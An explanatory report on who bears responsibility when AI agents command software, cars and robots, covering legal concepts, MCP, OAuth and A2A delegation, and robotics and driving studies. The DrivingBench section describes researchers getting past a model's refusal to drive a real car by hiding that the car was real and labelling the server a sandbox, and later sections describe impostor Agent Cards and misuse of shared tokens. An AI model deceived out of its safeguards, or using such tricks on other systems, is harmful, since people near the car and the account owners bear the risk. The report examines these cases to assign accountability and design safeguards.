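# Accountability when one AI system operates other machines and software on a user's behalf

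## The parties between a user's request and a machine's action

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by acting in other systems as well as producing text. It may book a ticket, turn down a thermostat, start a vehicle or pass part of the work to another AI service. An operated system is any software, device, vehicle or service that the agent commands. Current agents generally combine a large language model, the kind of model used in chatbots, with software that turns the model's output into commands for operated systems.

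Several companies usually supply the parts of an agent system, so an agent's mistake can hurt somebody even though no single company controlled the whole process. This raises the questions of who is responsible for the harm and where a person or institution could have intervened between the request and its effect. The questions are related, because a party that could have stopped an action and did not is easier to blame than one that never had the chance.

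### From the request to the car

Suppose someone arriving by train types into a phone assistant, "Bring my car to the north entrance." The car is in a car park a few streets away and can drive itself over short distances. The traveller is the user, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The deployer is the business that offers the assistant, configured it and connected it to the car. The model developer, another company, trained the AI model inside the assistant. The agent sends its request to a tool server, a program, often run by a third party, that turns an agent's requests into commands to an operated system. The carmaker built the operated system and perhaps also the online service that receives remote commands. The car may also encounter people on the street, such as a cyclist, who did not agree to any of this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues,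 2026) calls a person in that position the "recipient" of the AI's action.

What these parties can see, decide and stop varies from product to product. A typical arrangement would be:

| Party | Can see | Can decide | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The request and whatever the app displays | The goal, and whether to use the assistant at all | The trip, if the app has a cancel button and there is time to press it |
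| Deployer | The agent's instructions and its own logs | Which tools the agent has, and which actions need a person's approval | The agent, or its access to the car |
| Model developer | Test results and known weaknesses, seldom the particular trip | The model's training and built-in limits | The model's availability to customers, rarely one trip |
| Tool-server operator | The agent's request and the command sent on, seldom the reason for it | Which commands the server accepts | Any command that passes through the server |
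| Carmaker | The command and the car's sensor data, not the conversation | How the car responds to remote commands and obstacles | The car itself, through its brakes or a block on remote commands |
| Bystander | A moving car | Nothing in the chain | Nothing, beyond getting out of the way |

Reed and colleagues find that knowledge is similarly scattered across AI supply chains. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them. Deployers, often smaller and less technically able, adapt the models to the settings where harm occurs. Users understand their own purposes best but may not know about weaknesses found earlier in the chain. Knowledge goes unshared partly because of commercial secrecy and partly because a supplier may not realise it has created a risk. Some risks also arise only when systems are combined. For example, a tool server might convert "north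 entrance" into map coordinates that lie in a cycle lane, and the car might accept any coordinates on a public road, even though each program works as its makers intended. Microsoft funded this work, though its argument would extend regulation to companies like Microsoft.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also argues that a model developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when a business combines the model with particular tools in a particular environment. The developer still has a substantial role. Limits on prohibited content, for example, work more reliably when they are built into the model than when every business that uses it has to add its own.

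Real chains are often longer than this one. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also lists platform providers and app developers. A chain can also be shorter, because one organisation may fill several roles. A carmaker with its own assistant could be deployer, tool-server operator and manufacturer at once, which would leave the cyclist fewer companies to pursue.

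Sources agree more on the roles than on what to call them. Under the EU's AI Act, a "provider" develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a "deployer" uses one under its authority. The business behind the assistant might therefore be a provider, but the traveller would not be a deployer, because the Act treats personal, non-professional use separately. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, had to work out again who held which role because the incident databases used "deployer" and "developer" in other senses. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" only for the business between developer and user, which fits the car example.

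### Advice and action

If the traveller had asked a chatbot where to park, it would have replied with text, and nothing would have moved until somebody acted on it. Reed and colleagues argue that, because a human makes that decision, an AI system that only analyses and presents information does not change who holds regulatory responsibility. They concede that people drift into approving suggestions without thought, but even then someone could have refused.

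With an agent, there may be no such moment. The user sets the goal, and the agent chooses the means and revises them as information comes in. Reed and colleagues call the person's role goal autonomy and the machine's role solution autonomy. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on the law of agency, says that users delegate "outcomes, not just clicks". The system's design determines how much a person still decides. IMDA describes arrangements ranging from a person approving every action, to approval only at critical steps such as large payments, to an agent acting alone, with a possible audit afterwards. In the car example, the deployer would normally choose the arrangement, and the traveller might never learn there was a choice.

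One request can also set off many actions. To fetch the car, the agent may look up the train's arrival time, pay the parking charge, open the barrier and only then send a destination. The systems it uses belong to a railway, a payment company, a car-park operator and a carmaker, none of which necessarily knows what the others received. Errors can grow from one step to the next. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, causing later steps to order far too much or too little stock. Testing is harder when an agent uses another organisation's systems, because the tester may not be able to see how they work.

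### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

A party can be responsible in one sense but not another. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) draw on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish between causing an outcome, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable and being morally responsible.

Being a cause is the easiest condition to meet. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. If the car hits the cyclist, the set might contain the traveller's request, the model's choice of command, the tool server's coordinates, the car's failure to brake and the cyclist's presence in the lane. If any one of these were missing, the rest would not have sufficed, so each is a cause, including the cyclist.

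Courts in the English-speaking world usually begin with a simpler test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as asking whether the victim would have suffered the harm but for the defendant's act. The two tests give different results when either of two acts would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose two people in one household have assistants that send the car the same faulty command at the same instant. The collision would still happen without either one of the commands, so neither person is a cause under the but-for test. Both are causes under the necessary-element test, since each command completes a sufficient set of its own, and judges impose liability on each culpable party in such cases.

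Courts then ask whether the cause was "proximate", a loose requirement that excludes freakish or remote connections. A later human act can break the chain of causation if the person acted freely, independently and with serious culpability, usually on purpose. This rule concerns responsible human beings, so it does not seem to cover an AI agent's choice of a bad route, and a deployer could not easily escape liability by pointing to that choice.

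Most accounts of moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), require a causal connection with some control over the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. The traveller acted freely but could hardly have known about the coordinates. The model developer may have known that its model misreads place names but not that anyone would attach it to a car. When many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible, which philosophers call the problem of "many hands". The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all contributed, and the investigators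 Leveson and Turner found it hard to blame any single person.

Porter and colleagues argue that the blame cannot rest with the AI agent. They say AI systems are not legal persons anywhere, and are not moral agents either, because they cannot choose not to act as they do. The philosophers Floridi and Sanders hold instead that a sufficiently interactive, autonomous and adaptive program can be morally accountable without being responsible, in that people can modify or delete it. Deborah Johnson objects that this draws attention away from the people who build and use the program. Her objection is strong here, since deleting an assistant does nothing for an injured cyclist. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does give "the agent", meaning the software that coordinates model and tools, the main responsibility for shielding users from harm, but in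 law such a duty could only bind whoever runs that software.

Intuitively, however, people tend to see the AI as the main cause. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants gave the AI more causal responsibility than the human when the human set the goal and the AI chose the means, as in the traveller's case. Adding the developer to the scenario lowered their ratings of the human user but not of the AI. Yet the AI is the only participant that, as the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out, can neither pay damages nor appear in court.

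Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. Accountability is broader and means being identifiable as responsible for an action, having to explain it, and bearing consequences for it. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, describes it as a relation to a forum, such as a regulator, a manager or an electorate, that can request information, discuss it and impose a sanction. Kun argues that there is no accountability without the sanction. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that, with liability, the search for someone to pay can end once one party is found, which excuses the others, whereas accountability extends to everyone connected with the outcome.

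So the answers can differ within a single accident. The carmaker might have to pay the cyclist. The deployer might still have to explain to a regulator why its agent could move a car without anyone's approval. The traveller helped cause the accident but did nothing wrong. A manager at the model developer who ignored a known weakness might deserve blame, even if no court ever assigns it.

### The basic legal vocabulary

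Much of the recent discussion of these terms concerns England and Wales, where the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* in July 2026. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the panel's conclusion that existing law can largely cope without a special regime for AI. This is an informed prediction, since few AI liability cases have yet reached the courts, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's note *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

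Between strangers, liability for accidents normally depends on fault, meaning carelessness. The usual claim is negligence, and Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* lists its elements as a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm. A deployer might well be in breach if it connected its agent to cars without testing the connection, but not if it took every reasonable precaution, however badly the cyclist was hurt.

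Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, though a claimant might still have to show, for example, that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. English law applies strict liability only in limited situations, so a claimant cannot choose it just because fault is hard to prove.

Vicarious liability means being legally responsible for another's acts. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* gives the familiar example of an employer who must pay for a wrong that an employee commits at work. The Taskforce considers that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system as such, because the system has no legal personality and so commits no wrong. A deployer can still be vicariously liable for the engineer who configured the agent carelessly.

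When more than one party is responsible, joint and several liability lets the injured person claim the whole sum from any of them. Suppose the cyclist's losses are £100,000, and a court attributes half to the deployer, 30 per cent to the carmaker and 20 per cent to the tool-server operator. The cyclist may collect all £100,000 from the carmaker, which then has to recover £70,000 from the other two. If the tool-server operator is bankrupt, the other two companies bear its £20,000 share. The companies may also have contracts that shift the final cost among themselves, for instance through indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses). The cyclist signed no such contract, and Frankfurt Kurnit notes that these contracts do not bind consumers.

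The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person has to prove, among other things, that the defendant's conduct caused the harm, as Robolawyer's *Liability for harms caused by AI* (2026) explains. The law firm Ashurst expects causation to be perhaps the hardest element to prove in practice, and the opacity of AI systems also makes fault difficult to establish. The cyclist saw only a car, while the request, the model's output, the command and the sensor data are in the records of the companies that the cyclist would have to sue.

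## How an AI agent commands software, devices and vehicles

The way an agent sends commands affects what those companies' records contain and how much the companies can find out about who was acting. An agent can operate a program through its screen as a person would, send commands to an API (an interface through which one program sends commands to another), or call a tool server. Separately, agents vary in how much they decide. An agent might give a car a destination and leave the driving to the car, or it might set the angle of the steering wheel itself.

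### Operating a screen

Computer use means operating software through its screen. Suppose the car park in the traveller's case takes payment only through a website. Under the procedure in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, developer documentation from the company behind the Claude models, the assistant would pay the charge like this:

1. The deployer's application sends the model the task and a list of available actions, such as taking a screenshot, clicking and typing.
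2. The model asks for a screenshot. The application takes one and returns the image.
3. The model replies with an action, for example a left click 512 pixels from the left edge of the image and 742 from the top.
4. The application performs the click and returns the result, usually with a new screenshot.
5. The model examines the new image and either asks for another action or, once it judges the task finished, replies in text.

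The model has no direct connection to the computer. The deployer's application carries out every click and could refuse any of them. OpenAI describes much the same loop and warns developers that a "completed" status on a requested action means only that the model has finished writing the request. A log of the model's output is therefore poor evidence that a click happened, and an investigator would want the application's own log. Anthropic says that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked and continues without checking the result.

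Approval is harder when actions come in groups. A single reply from the model may contain a click, some typing and another click, which could be enough to complete a payment. Anthropic advises deployers who want a person's confirmation to ask for it before each action, because asking once per reply could be too late. One of OpenAI's sample programs rechecks a button's position just before clicking, because the page may have changed since the approval. OpenAI recommends letting its GPT-6 Astra model write short programs that operate the screen. These programs can contain loops and conditions, so a person who approves one may be approving actions that depend on what the page shows later.

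The website's owner learns little about any of this. According to Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use*, the agent clicks, types and scrolls as a person would, so it can use applications that weren't designed for automation. The website receives ordinary mouse and keyboard input from a logged-in account. Its owner might notice odd timing, but nothing in the loop requires the deployer to disclose that an agent is acting, and the car park's records would normally show that the traveller paid.

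### Calling an API

With an API, the agent's software sends a structured command, such as "lock" plus the identity of a car, without using a screen. *tescmd*, an open-source program for controlling Tesla cars, works this way. During setup, the owner registers an application with Tesla, creates a cryptographic key and enrols it with the car. The program then signs commands with the key and sends them through the Fleet API, Tesla's interface for outside software.

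A signature is stronger evidence than a click, because it lets the car check that the command came from an enrolled key. But it does not show whether a person or a model decided to send the command. The owner can type a *tescmd* command by hand, or an agent can call the same command as a tool, and the program signs it in both cases. If the owner and an agent share a key, Tesla's records alone may not show which of them unlocked the car.

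### Calling a tool server

Every API has its own commands, so somebody has to write software to connect each one to an agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) reduces that work by giving models a standard way to discover and call outside tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July, describes the steps. The client, a program on the agent's side, requests a list of tools from the tool server. The server returns each tool's name, description and required inputs. The model picks a tool and its inputs, and the client sends them to the server. The server runs the tool and returns a result or an error. If the error concerns the inputs, the client should pass it back to the model so that the model can correct them and try again.

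In the traveller's case, the model might choose a destination-setting tool and enter "north entrance". The tool server would then send its own command, with coordinates, to the carmaker's API, and the carmaker would receive only that second command.

The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a person choosing each one. It recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, and that applications show the user the inputs before sending them. The protocol does not require either measure or prescribe a particular way of involving the user, so a deployer could follow its mandatory rules and still have no approval step.

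The tool server may also receive little information about the caller. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires each request to state the protocol version and the client's technical capabilities. The client's name and version are optional, self-reported and unverified, and the specification warns against using them for security decisions. Model Context Protocol's current draft keeps that warning. None of the required fields identifies the user, the deployer or the model. A server that requires a login can connect the request to an account, but the account holder may never have seen the command.

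The protocol is also stateless, so the server must process each request independently, without assuming that two requests over one connection belong to the same conversation. Unless the client sent the earlier context or an identifier linking the steps, the server might receive a destination with no record that the traveller had first mentioned a train and an entrance. The carmaker is another step away, so it would need the tool server's records to find out which assistant was involved and the deployer's records to find out what the traveller asked for.

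### From destinations to motors

Commands also differ in level. At a high level, the agent chooses a destination and the machine works out how to get there. At an intermediate level, the agent gives simple orders such as "forward, slowly" to a trained controller, a separate program that has learned to turn them into coordinated movement. At the lowest level, the agent sets the force or position of each motor.

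*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic in July, tested how much the level matters. It evaluated twelve models from five companies on simulated machines, including a Unitree Go2 (a four-legged robot with 12 joints), a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, a seven-jointed arm in a kitchen, and toys such as a pendulum to balance. The study also included less formal trials on a physical Go2.

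The researchers varied both the machine and the interface. A model could choose the motor commands at every step, write a Python program to choose them, train a new controller by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score), or give orders to an already trained controller. Not every machine had all four interfaces.

Models scored poorly on low-level control of the robots. None got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. Some wrote programs that balanced the Go2 for nearly two seconds, but setting its motors directly was much harder. When models moved the arm's gripper themselves, they completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did best on these tasks and also had the highest overall score, 0.389, compared with 0.115 for the older Claude Opus 4.

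Models did far better with trained controllers. When a controller handled the Go2's walking and the model sent only speeds and turns, models could complete simple navigation tasks, and Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 across eleven of them. That score is not directly comparable with the arm's 5.5 per cent because the tasks were different. The arm allows a fair comparison because models attempted the same 40 kitchen tasks with and without MolmoAct, a trained controller that converts camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Each model could accept, edit or replace the movements MolmoAct proposed, and success rose substantially for every model.

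Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the language models generated commands, so slowness cannot account for the failures with legged robots in those tests. Real-time control would need about 83 commands a second, but a language model produced only one every few seconds. A legged robot has to coordinate many joints against gravity, momentum and contact with the ground, and a tiny uncorrected error can topple it. A trained controller has already learned that coordination, so the model only has to pick a direction.

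The arm had a fixed base and did not need to balance, so its low scores suggest a separate problem with judging where things are. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent when it could place a cursor on the camera image to identify an object and read its distance. Extra thinking time made little difference to most results.

On the 40 familiar tasks, MolmoAct did worse under every model's supervision than it did alone. Mythos Preview in particular overrode good proposals too often. But the strongest models had some successes on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed. A model's intervention can therefore cause a failure or prevent one, so an investigator would need to see both what the controller proposed and what the model sent on.

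The physical trials show how fault for an accident can be divided. Claude Opus 4.6 was steering a real Go2 robot using a crosshair that the researchers had drawn on the camera image. The model identified a small bin, reasoned that it was out of the way because it was left of the crosshair, and walked the robot straight into it. The robot dragged the bin for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped it. The walking controller had worked and the model had chosen a bad path, though the researchers thought the crosshair sometimes distracted the model from obstacles.

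Berman and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations should treat the level of access as a core part of the system, because tests of a model alone will understate what it can do with a good controller. For example, a developer might accurately report that its model cannot make a humanoid walk, and a deployer might then connect the model to a controller that can.

### A language model driving a Corolla

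In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) tested newer models on a real car that September. They fitted a 2022 Toyota Corolla with an aftermarket device running openpilot, open-source driving software, and laid out a 127-metre course of cones in an empty car park. The models chose the steering and speed, and openpilot converted those choices into commands for the car's steering, accelerator and brakes. The models therefore had more direct control than if they had only chosen a destination, but they did not control the motors directly.

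An MCP server gave each model three tools. `observe` returned camera images, the car's speed and steering, and the time left on the current command. To use `set_motion`, the model supplied a direction, a percentage of the available steering, a speed, a duration of 5 to 60 seconds, and a short reason for the log. `stop_now` braked the car.

A new command replaced the one in progress, and the car braked if a command ran out before another arrived. The software rejected requests for speeds above 3.5 metres per second, about 8 miles per hour, and would disengage if the measured speed stayed above 6 metres per second for half a second. A human driver sat behind the wheel with a foot over the brake, ready to stop the car if it left the course or approached an obstacle.

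Each model had up to three attempts in one conversation and could reflect after each failure. The table gives the share of the course the car covered.

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt | Median time from previous tool call to motion command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | Not needed | 4.9 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 seconds |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 seconds |
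| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 seconds |

On the successful run, Astra reached the finish zone 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command. A person would need well under a minute. Each model had only one conversation, so the ranking is weak evidence, but the successful run shows that a general-purpose model can drive a real car around a simple course at low speed. The human driver braked to end all ten failed attempts, and nobody recorded a collision.

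Eight attempts failed at the first turn, where the models misread which side of a line of cones the lane was on. Delay also caused trouble because the car kept moving while a model processed its next command. The car typically travelled about 4 metres between the camera taking the last image Astra received and Astra's command taking effect. Fable let every command expire before sending the next, and the car braked at each expiry, so on Fable's second attempt it was moving only 15 per cent of the time. This braking made Fable's slowness fairly harmless but did not guarantee safety because, as Grok noted after one failure, the car can still roll into a cone after braking starts.

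The researchers' instructions and the car's speed control also introduced errors. The instructions gave the time for a right-angle turn at full steering and 1 metre per second as about 60 seconds, but measurements from the test imply about 25. On its last attempt, Sol commanded 1 metre per second, but the car reached 2.8 because of a quirk in how the software started it from rest. If the car had hit something, the model's judgement, the researchers' instructions and the speed control might all have contributed. Ramabadran and colleagues could distinguish these causes because they had synchronised the video, the commands and the car's measurements. An ordinary deployer might not have such complete records.

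### Whether the model agrees to drive

Before the final tests, Astra often refused to drive, while Sol drove with the same prompts and tools. Astra sometimes agreed when the prompt said it was controlling a real Corolla. It consistently refused when the `observe` tool reported a physical vehicle and the prompt told it to treat the tool's reports as true.

When Ramabadran and colleagues told Astra that a licensed driver had a foot over the brake and that the car had completed more than ten supervised runs, it refused earlier, before calling any tool. When they told it to call tools without thinking, it drove in none of 16 conversations. Some attempts to pass the task off as a simulation worked until Astra concluded from the camera images that the car was real.

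The researchers eventually removed most of the reminders of physical danger. The `observe` tool no longer reported whether the vehicle was real, the server's name included the word "sandbox", and the prompt described the task's steps but not the experiment. Every model then drove on every attempt. The final prompt still mentioned a vehicle, parked cars and collisions, so the models had some indication of what they were doing.

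A refusal of this kind is a weak safeguard, because the deployer controls much of what the model reads about its situation. The same model can also be far less cautious elsewhere. Ramabadran and colleagues cite RoboHarm, a robot-arm test in which Astra refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions. But a deployer who rewords a prompt until the model stops refusing has been warned, even if inconsistently, and would find it hard to argue later that the model alone decided to drive.

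### Tesla tool servers and Waymo's assistant

Current products give assistants less control over driving than DrivingBench did, but some give them considerable control over the car's other functions. Teslemetry, a third-party service, runs a tool server that connects Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and other assistants to Tesla cars and home batteries. According to Teslemetry's *Introduction*, an assistant can use every vehicle and energy command in Tesla's Fleet API, including those that lock the doors, warm the cabin and start charging. For nearly all cars, the owner must first install a virtual key.

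Teslemetry's *Talk to your Tesla* tells owners that a connected agent has the same control over their Tesla products as they do, and that the connection has no read-only mode. It advises them to connect only agents they trust and to keep command approval on where the assistant's software allows it. It also says that owners who want an assistant that can only read information should disable the `send_command` tool. They may also have to disable the separate tools Teslemetry offers for common commands, such as locking the doors, because these work without `send_command`.

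*tescmd* lets an agent lock the car, open its windows, start it remotely, and send it destinations and multi-stop routes. Its command list includes nothing for steering, accelerating or braking. The driver can ignore a bad destination from the agent, but nobody has a chance to stop the agent from unlocking the doors on the wrong street unless the owner has kept approvals on.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, gives its assistant less control. *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company had opened its new vans to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The vans carry an assistant based on Google's Gemini, which riders can ask to change the temperature, explain a landmark or have the car pull over. Waymo (2026) states that the assistant does not control the car's movement or route beyond pullover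 requests, and that it has no access to live driving data. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) describes Gemini as operating "entirely independently" of Waymo's driving system, which leaves out the pullover request. These are the companies' own descriptions, so an investigator would want to confirm the separation from the car's records.

If the separation works as described, it makes some accidents easier to explain. When a Waymo van hits a cyclist mid-route, the assistant cannot have chosen the path, so the focus is on the driving system and the company that runs it. Responsibility is less clear when the van pulls over into a cycle lane. The rider and the assistant prompt the stop, but Waymo calls this a request, which suggests that its driving system still decides where and when to stop.

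With the Tesla tool servers, the agent can use any function the server offers with the owner's authority, and the car largely does as instructed. The important decisions are then which command the agent chooses and, before that, which tools the owner and the deployer enable and whether they require approval. In DrivingBench, the model controlled steering and speed from moment to moment, but the person at the brake could overrule it at any time and did so ten times. Without that person, the speed cap and the expiring commands would have limited how fast and how long the car moved, but neither would have detected an obstacle.

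The traveller's car receives a high-level command and drives itself. The assistant and the tool server determine where the car goes, and the carmaker's software determines how it gets there, including whether it brakes for a cyclist. An agent can therefore send a car somewhere it should not be without controlling the steering.

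## How permission passes from the user to an agent and onward

A machine that receives a command can only check whether it comes with a credential the machine accepts, such as a login, a signature or a token. It has no direct evidence of what its owner wants. The credential's contents determine how much of the owner's decision the machine can check and an investigator can later reconstruct. When one agent delegates work to another, the credential may pass through several companies' systems after the owner gives permission.

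### Granting access with OAuth

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. Model Context Protocol (2026) uses it to protect tool servers. An authorization server, which may belong to a separate company, issues tokens to the client on the agent's side, and the client presents them to the tool server.

Suppose the traveller wants the assistant to be able to lock and unlock the car. The procedure is roughly this:

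1. The client sends the traveller's browser to the authorization server. It states the scope it wants (the set of actions the token will permit) and the tool server where it will use the token.
2. The traveller logs in and sees a consent screen that names the assistant and lists the access it wants.
3. If the traveller agrees, the authorization server gives the client an access token.
4. The client attaches the token to each request. The tool server checks that the token is genuine and still valid, that it covers the action, and that it names this server as the intended recipient.
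5. When the token expires, the client needs a new one. If it also holds a refresh token, it can get one without asking the traveller again.

The traveller can also revoke the access early, usually from a settings page.

The intended recipient matters because the traveller may have granted tokens to several services. Model Context Protocol requires clients to name the recipient when they request a token, and requires servers to check that a token was meant for them. Without that check, a dishonest parking service could try to use its parking token on the car. The rule also means the tool server needs a separate credential for the carmaker's API, so the carmaker may never see the token that the traveller approved.

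A tool server does not have to act on a valid token. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the Model Context Protocol, explains that the server also enforces its own policy, so its operator could refuse to unlock cars at night even if the token permits it. Some servers may check nothing, because the protocol's *Authorization* (November 2025 revision) makes authorization optional.

The traveller consents to a type of access, and the agent chooses the individual commands later. A token for locking and unlocking works on the occasion the traveller had in mind, but it works equally well at three in the morning on another street. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds open identity software for agents, points out that the OAuth procedure does not tie permission to a task's purpose or end it when the task ends. AGNTCY calls this standing authority,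 as opposed to task-bound authority, which would cover one task and then expire.

An agent's standing authority can broaden during a long task. If the agent needs more access partway through, the client can send the user back to the consent screen. Under the July 2026 revision, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, clients should keep the scopes they have already requested when they ask for more. This prevents the agent from losing access mid-task, but it also lets permissions accumulate.

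### Using the traveller's own login

An agent that operates a website through the screen often skips this procedure. When the assistant pays for parking in a browser where the traveller is already logged in, it uses the traveller's session. The traveller sees no consent screen, and the agent's access is as broad as the traveller's own, with no separate expiry date. Ending the session to stop the agent would also log out the traveller.

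*From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* observes that people rarely give complete access to their computers even to other people they trust. It proposes treating the agent as a separate user with its own account and folder, a list of files and commands it may use, and no administrator rights. The agent's network traffic would pass through a program that logs connections and blocks any destination not on an approved list. If the owner wants an agent to draft emails but never send them, the system should withhold the sending function, because an instruction not to send works only if the agent obeys it.

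Giving an agent a separate account would work well on a personal computer, where existing Unix and Linux permissions can enforce the limits and the logs would show which account did what. On the web, each site would have to cooperate, so the car park would need to offer accounts or an API for agents. The article argues that companies have reason to do so, since they could then set separate rules and limits for agents. But it also mentions a legal dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, and Chinese apps that restricted ByteDance's phone agent, so some companies may prefer to keep agents out. The account would also need a link to the person behind it, or the site's operator would know that an agent had paid but not for whom.

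### Hiring another agent through A2A

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard that lets one AI agent find another and give it tasks. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) counts organizations that support the standard, some of which may not use it.

Suppose a courier needs to leave a parcel in the traveller's car. The traveller's assistant, agent A, hires the delivery company's agent, B. A first fetches B's Agent Card, a file in which B's operator describes the agent. Under the A2A specification, the card gives B's name, skills and network addresses, and it can also name the company behind B and the kinds of login B accepts. The operator can choose to sign the card so that A can check that nobody has altered it. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, warns that an attacker could copy a trusted card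 and change only the address, so that A sends its work to an impostor. Checking the signature would expose the change, but A's deployer would still have to decide whether to trust the company that signed.

A then sends a message, such as "Put parcel 88 in the car at the north entrance." B can answer directly or open a task with its own identifier. The task has a status, such as submitted, working, completed, failed or rejected. A can ask for the status repeatedly, keep a connection open for updates, or give B an address to send them to. Ghumare notes that A sees these states and the final result but not B's model, tools or plans. A's records could therefore show that B completed the delivery without showing how B opened the car.

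B's server has to authenticate every request, using ordinary web credentials that A obtains outside the protocol. These credentials identify the caller as A or its deployer. The A2A specification lets each operator decide what an authenticated caller may do, and neither A2A nor MCP defines a standard proof that the traveller approved this subtask.

The message also has no standard field for the operation A wants. With MCP, a request names a tool, so a server can apply a rule such as "ask before using `unlock_car`". AGNTCY explains that with A2A, B infers the job from free text, so a rule has no name to match. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which A would declare the intended operation. B would have to treat the declaration only as a limit, because otherwise A could give itself new powers by declaring them.

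A2A provides a way to ask for permission. If B needs approval to unlock the car, it can set its task to "authorization required" and explain why. A can then do the same with its own task, and the request passes up the chain until it reaches the traveller. The draft of the next specification says that this status does not itself grant permission, and that agents must not assume an approval covers later messages in the same task. It leaves the companies involved, or an extension, to define what an approval means, how long it lasts and how it can be revoked.

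The A2A specification recommends sending the resulting credential directly to B, since every agent that relays it may be able to read it. B may then resume work without A detecting it. A's deployer would have to follow the status updates to know when B resumed, and might still have no copy of the approval.

### Ten minutes of access to a car

At 14:00 the traveller lets A lock and unlock the car for ten minutes. At 14:03 B asks for permission to unlock it and read its location for fifteen minutes. B should receive only what its request and A's permission have in common:

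| Field | A's token | B's request | B's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Traveller | Traveller | Traveller |
| Agent acting | A | B | B, hired by A |
| Key that signs commands | A's | B's | B's |
| Intended recipient | Carmaker's command server | Same | Same |
| Car | Car 27 | Car 27 | Car 27 |
| Actions | Lock, unlock | Unlock, read location | Unlock |
| Valid | 14:00–14:10 | 14:03–14:18 | 14:03–14:10 |
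| Task | 501 | 502, part of 501 | 502, part of 501 |
| May pass permission on | Once | No | No |

The resulting permission covers only the actions that appear in both sets: {lock, unlock} ∩ {unlock, read location} = {unlock}. It expires at the earlier of the two expiry times, 14:10 rather than 14:18. If the issuer applies the same rules at every step, permission can shrink but never grow along the chain, however many agents join it.

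A would send its own token and B's request to the authorization server, which would issue the new token. OAuth already has a procedure for such exchanges. *AAP for OAuth 2.0*, an IETF working draft from February 2026, describes how to use it for chains of agents. South and colleagues named the general approach "authenticated delegation" in 2025. Under this approach, a credential should identify the user and the agent and state what the user has allowed.

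Now suppose A shares its own token with B, and the token works for anyone who holds it. B unlocks the car at 14:04, and the carmaker's log records the command as A's. B can also lock the car, which it never needed to do, and it can pass the token to a subcontractor. If the traveller becomes suspicious at 14:07 and revokes the token, A loses access along with B. An investigator would need A's or B's records to learn that B was involved.

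In this case the damage is limited because A's token was narrow. Teslemetry's Tesla tool server can give an assistant every vehicle command in Tesla's Fleet API. If A passed on a credential with that much access, B could start the car or open its windows until the credential expired or the owner revoked it.

Tying the token to A's cryptographic key would prevent B from using the token directly, because B could not sign with that key and the server would reject its commands. But A could still sign B's commands and forward them, and the log would again list only A.

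Even with the correct token, B can unlock the car but cannot lock it again, and A's permission ends at 14:10. Expiry prevents further commands but does not reverse the effects of earlier ones, so if the courier is late, the car may stand unlocked with no agent allowed to lock it. It would be better to let the permission to lock outlast the permission to unlock, since locking is the safer action.

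Revoking A's token should also revoke every token derived from it. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a proposal from a banking standards group, would give each subordinate agent a narrower token, cancel those tokens when the parent loses its authority, and link every action to the original task. Cancellation works only if the carmaker's server is informed of it. A server that checks only the signature and expiry time would accept B's token until 14:10.

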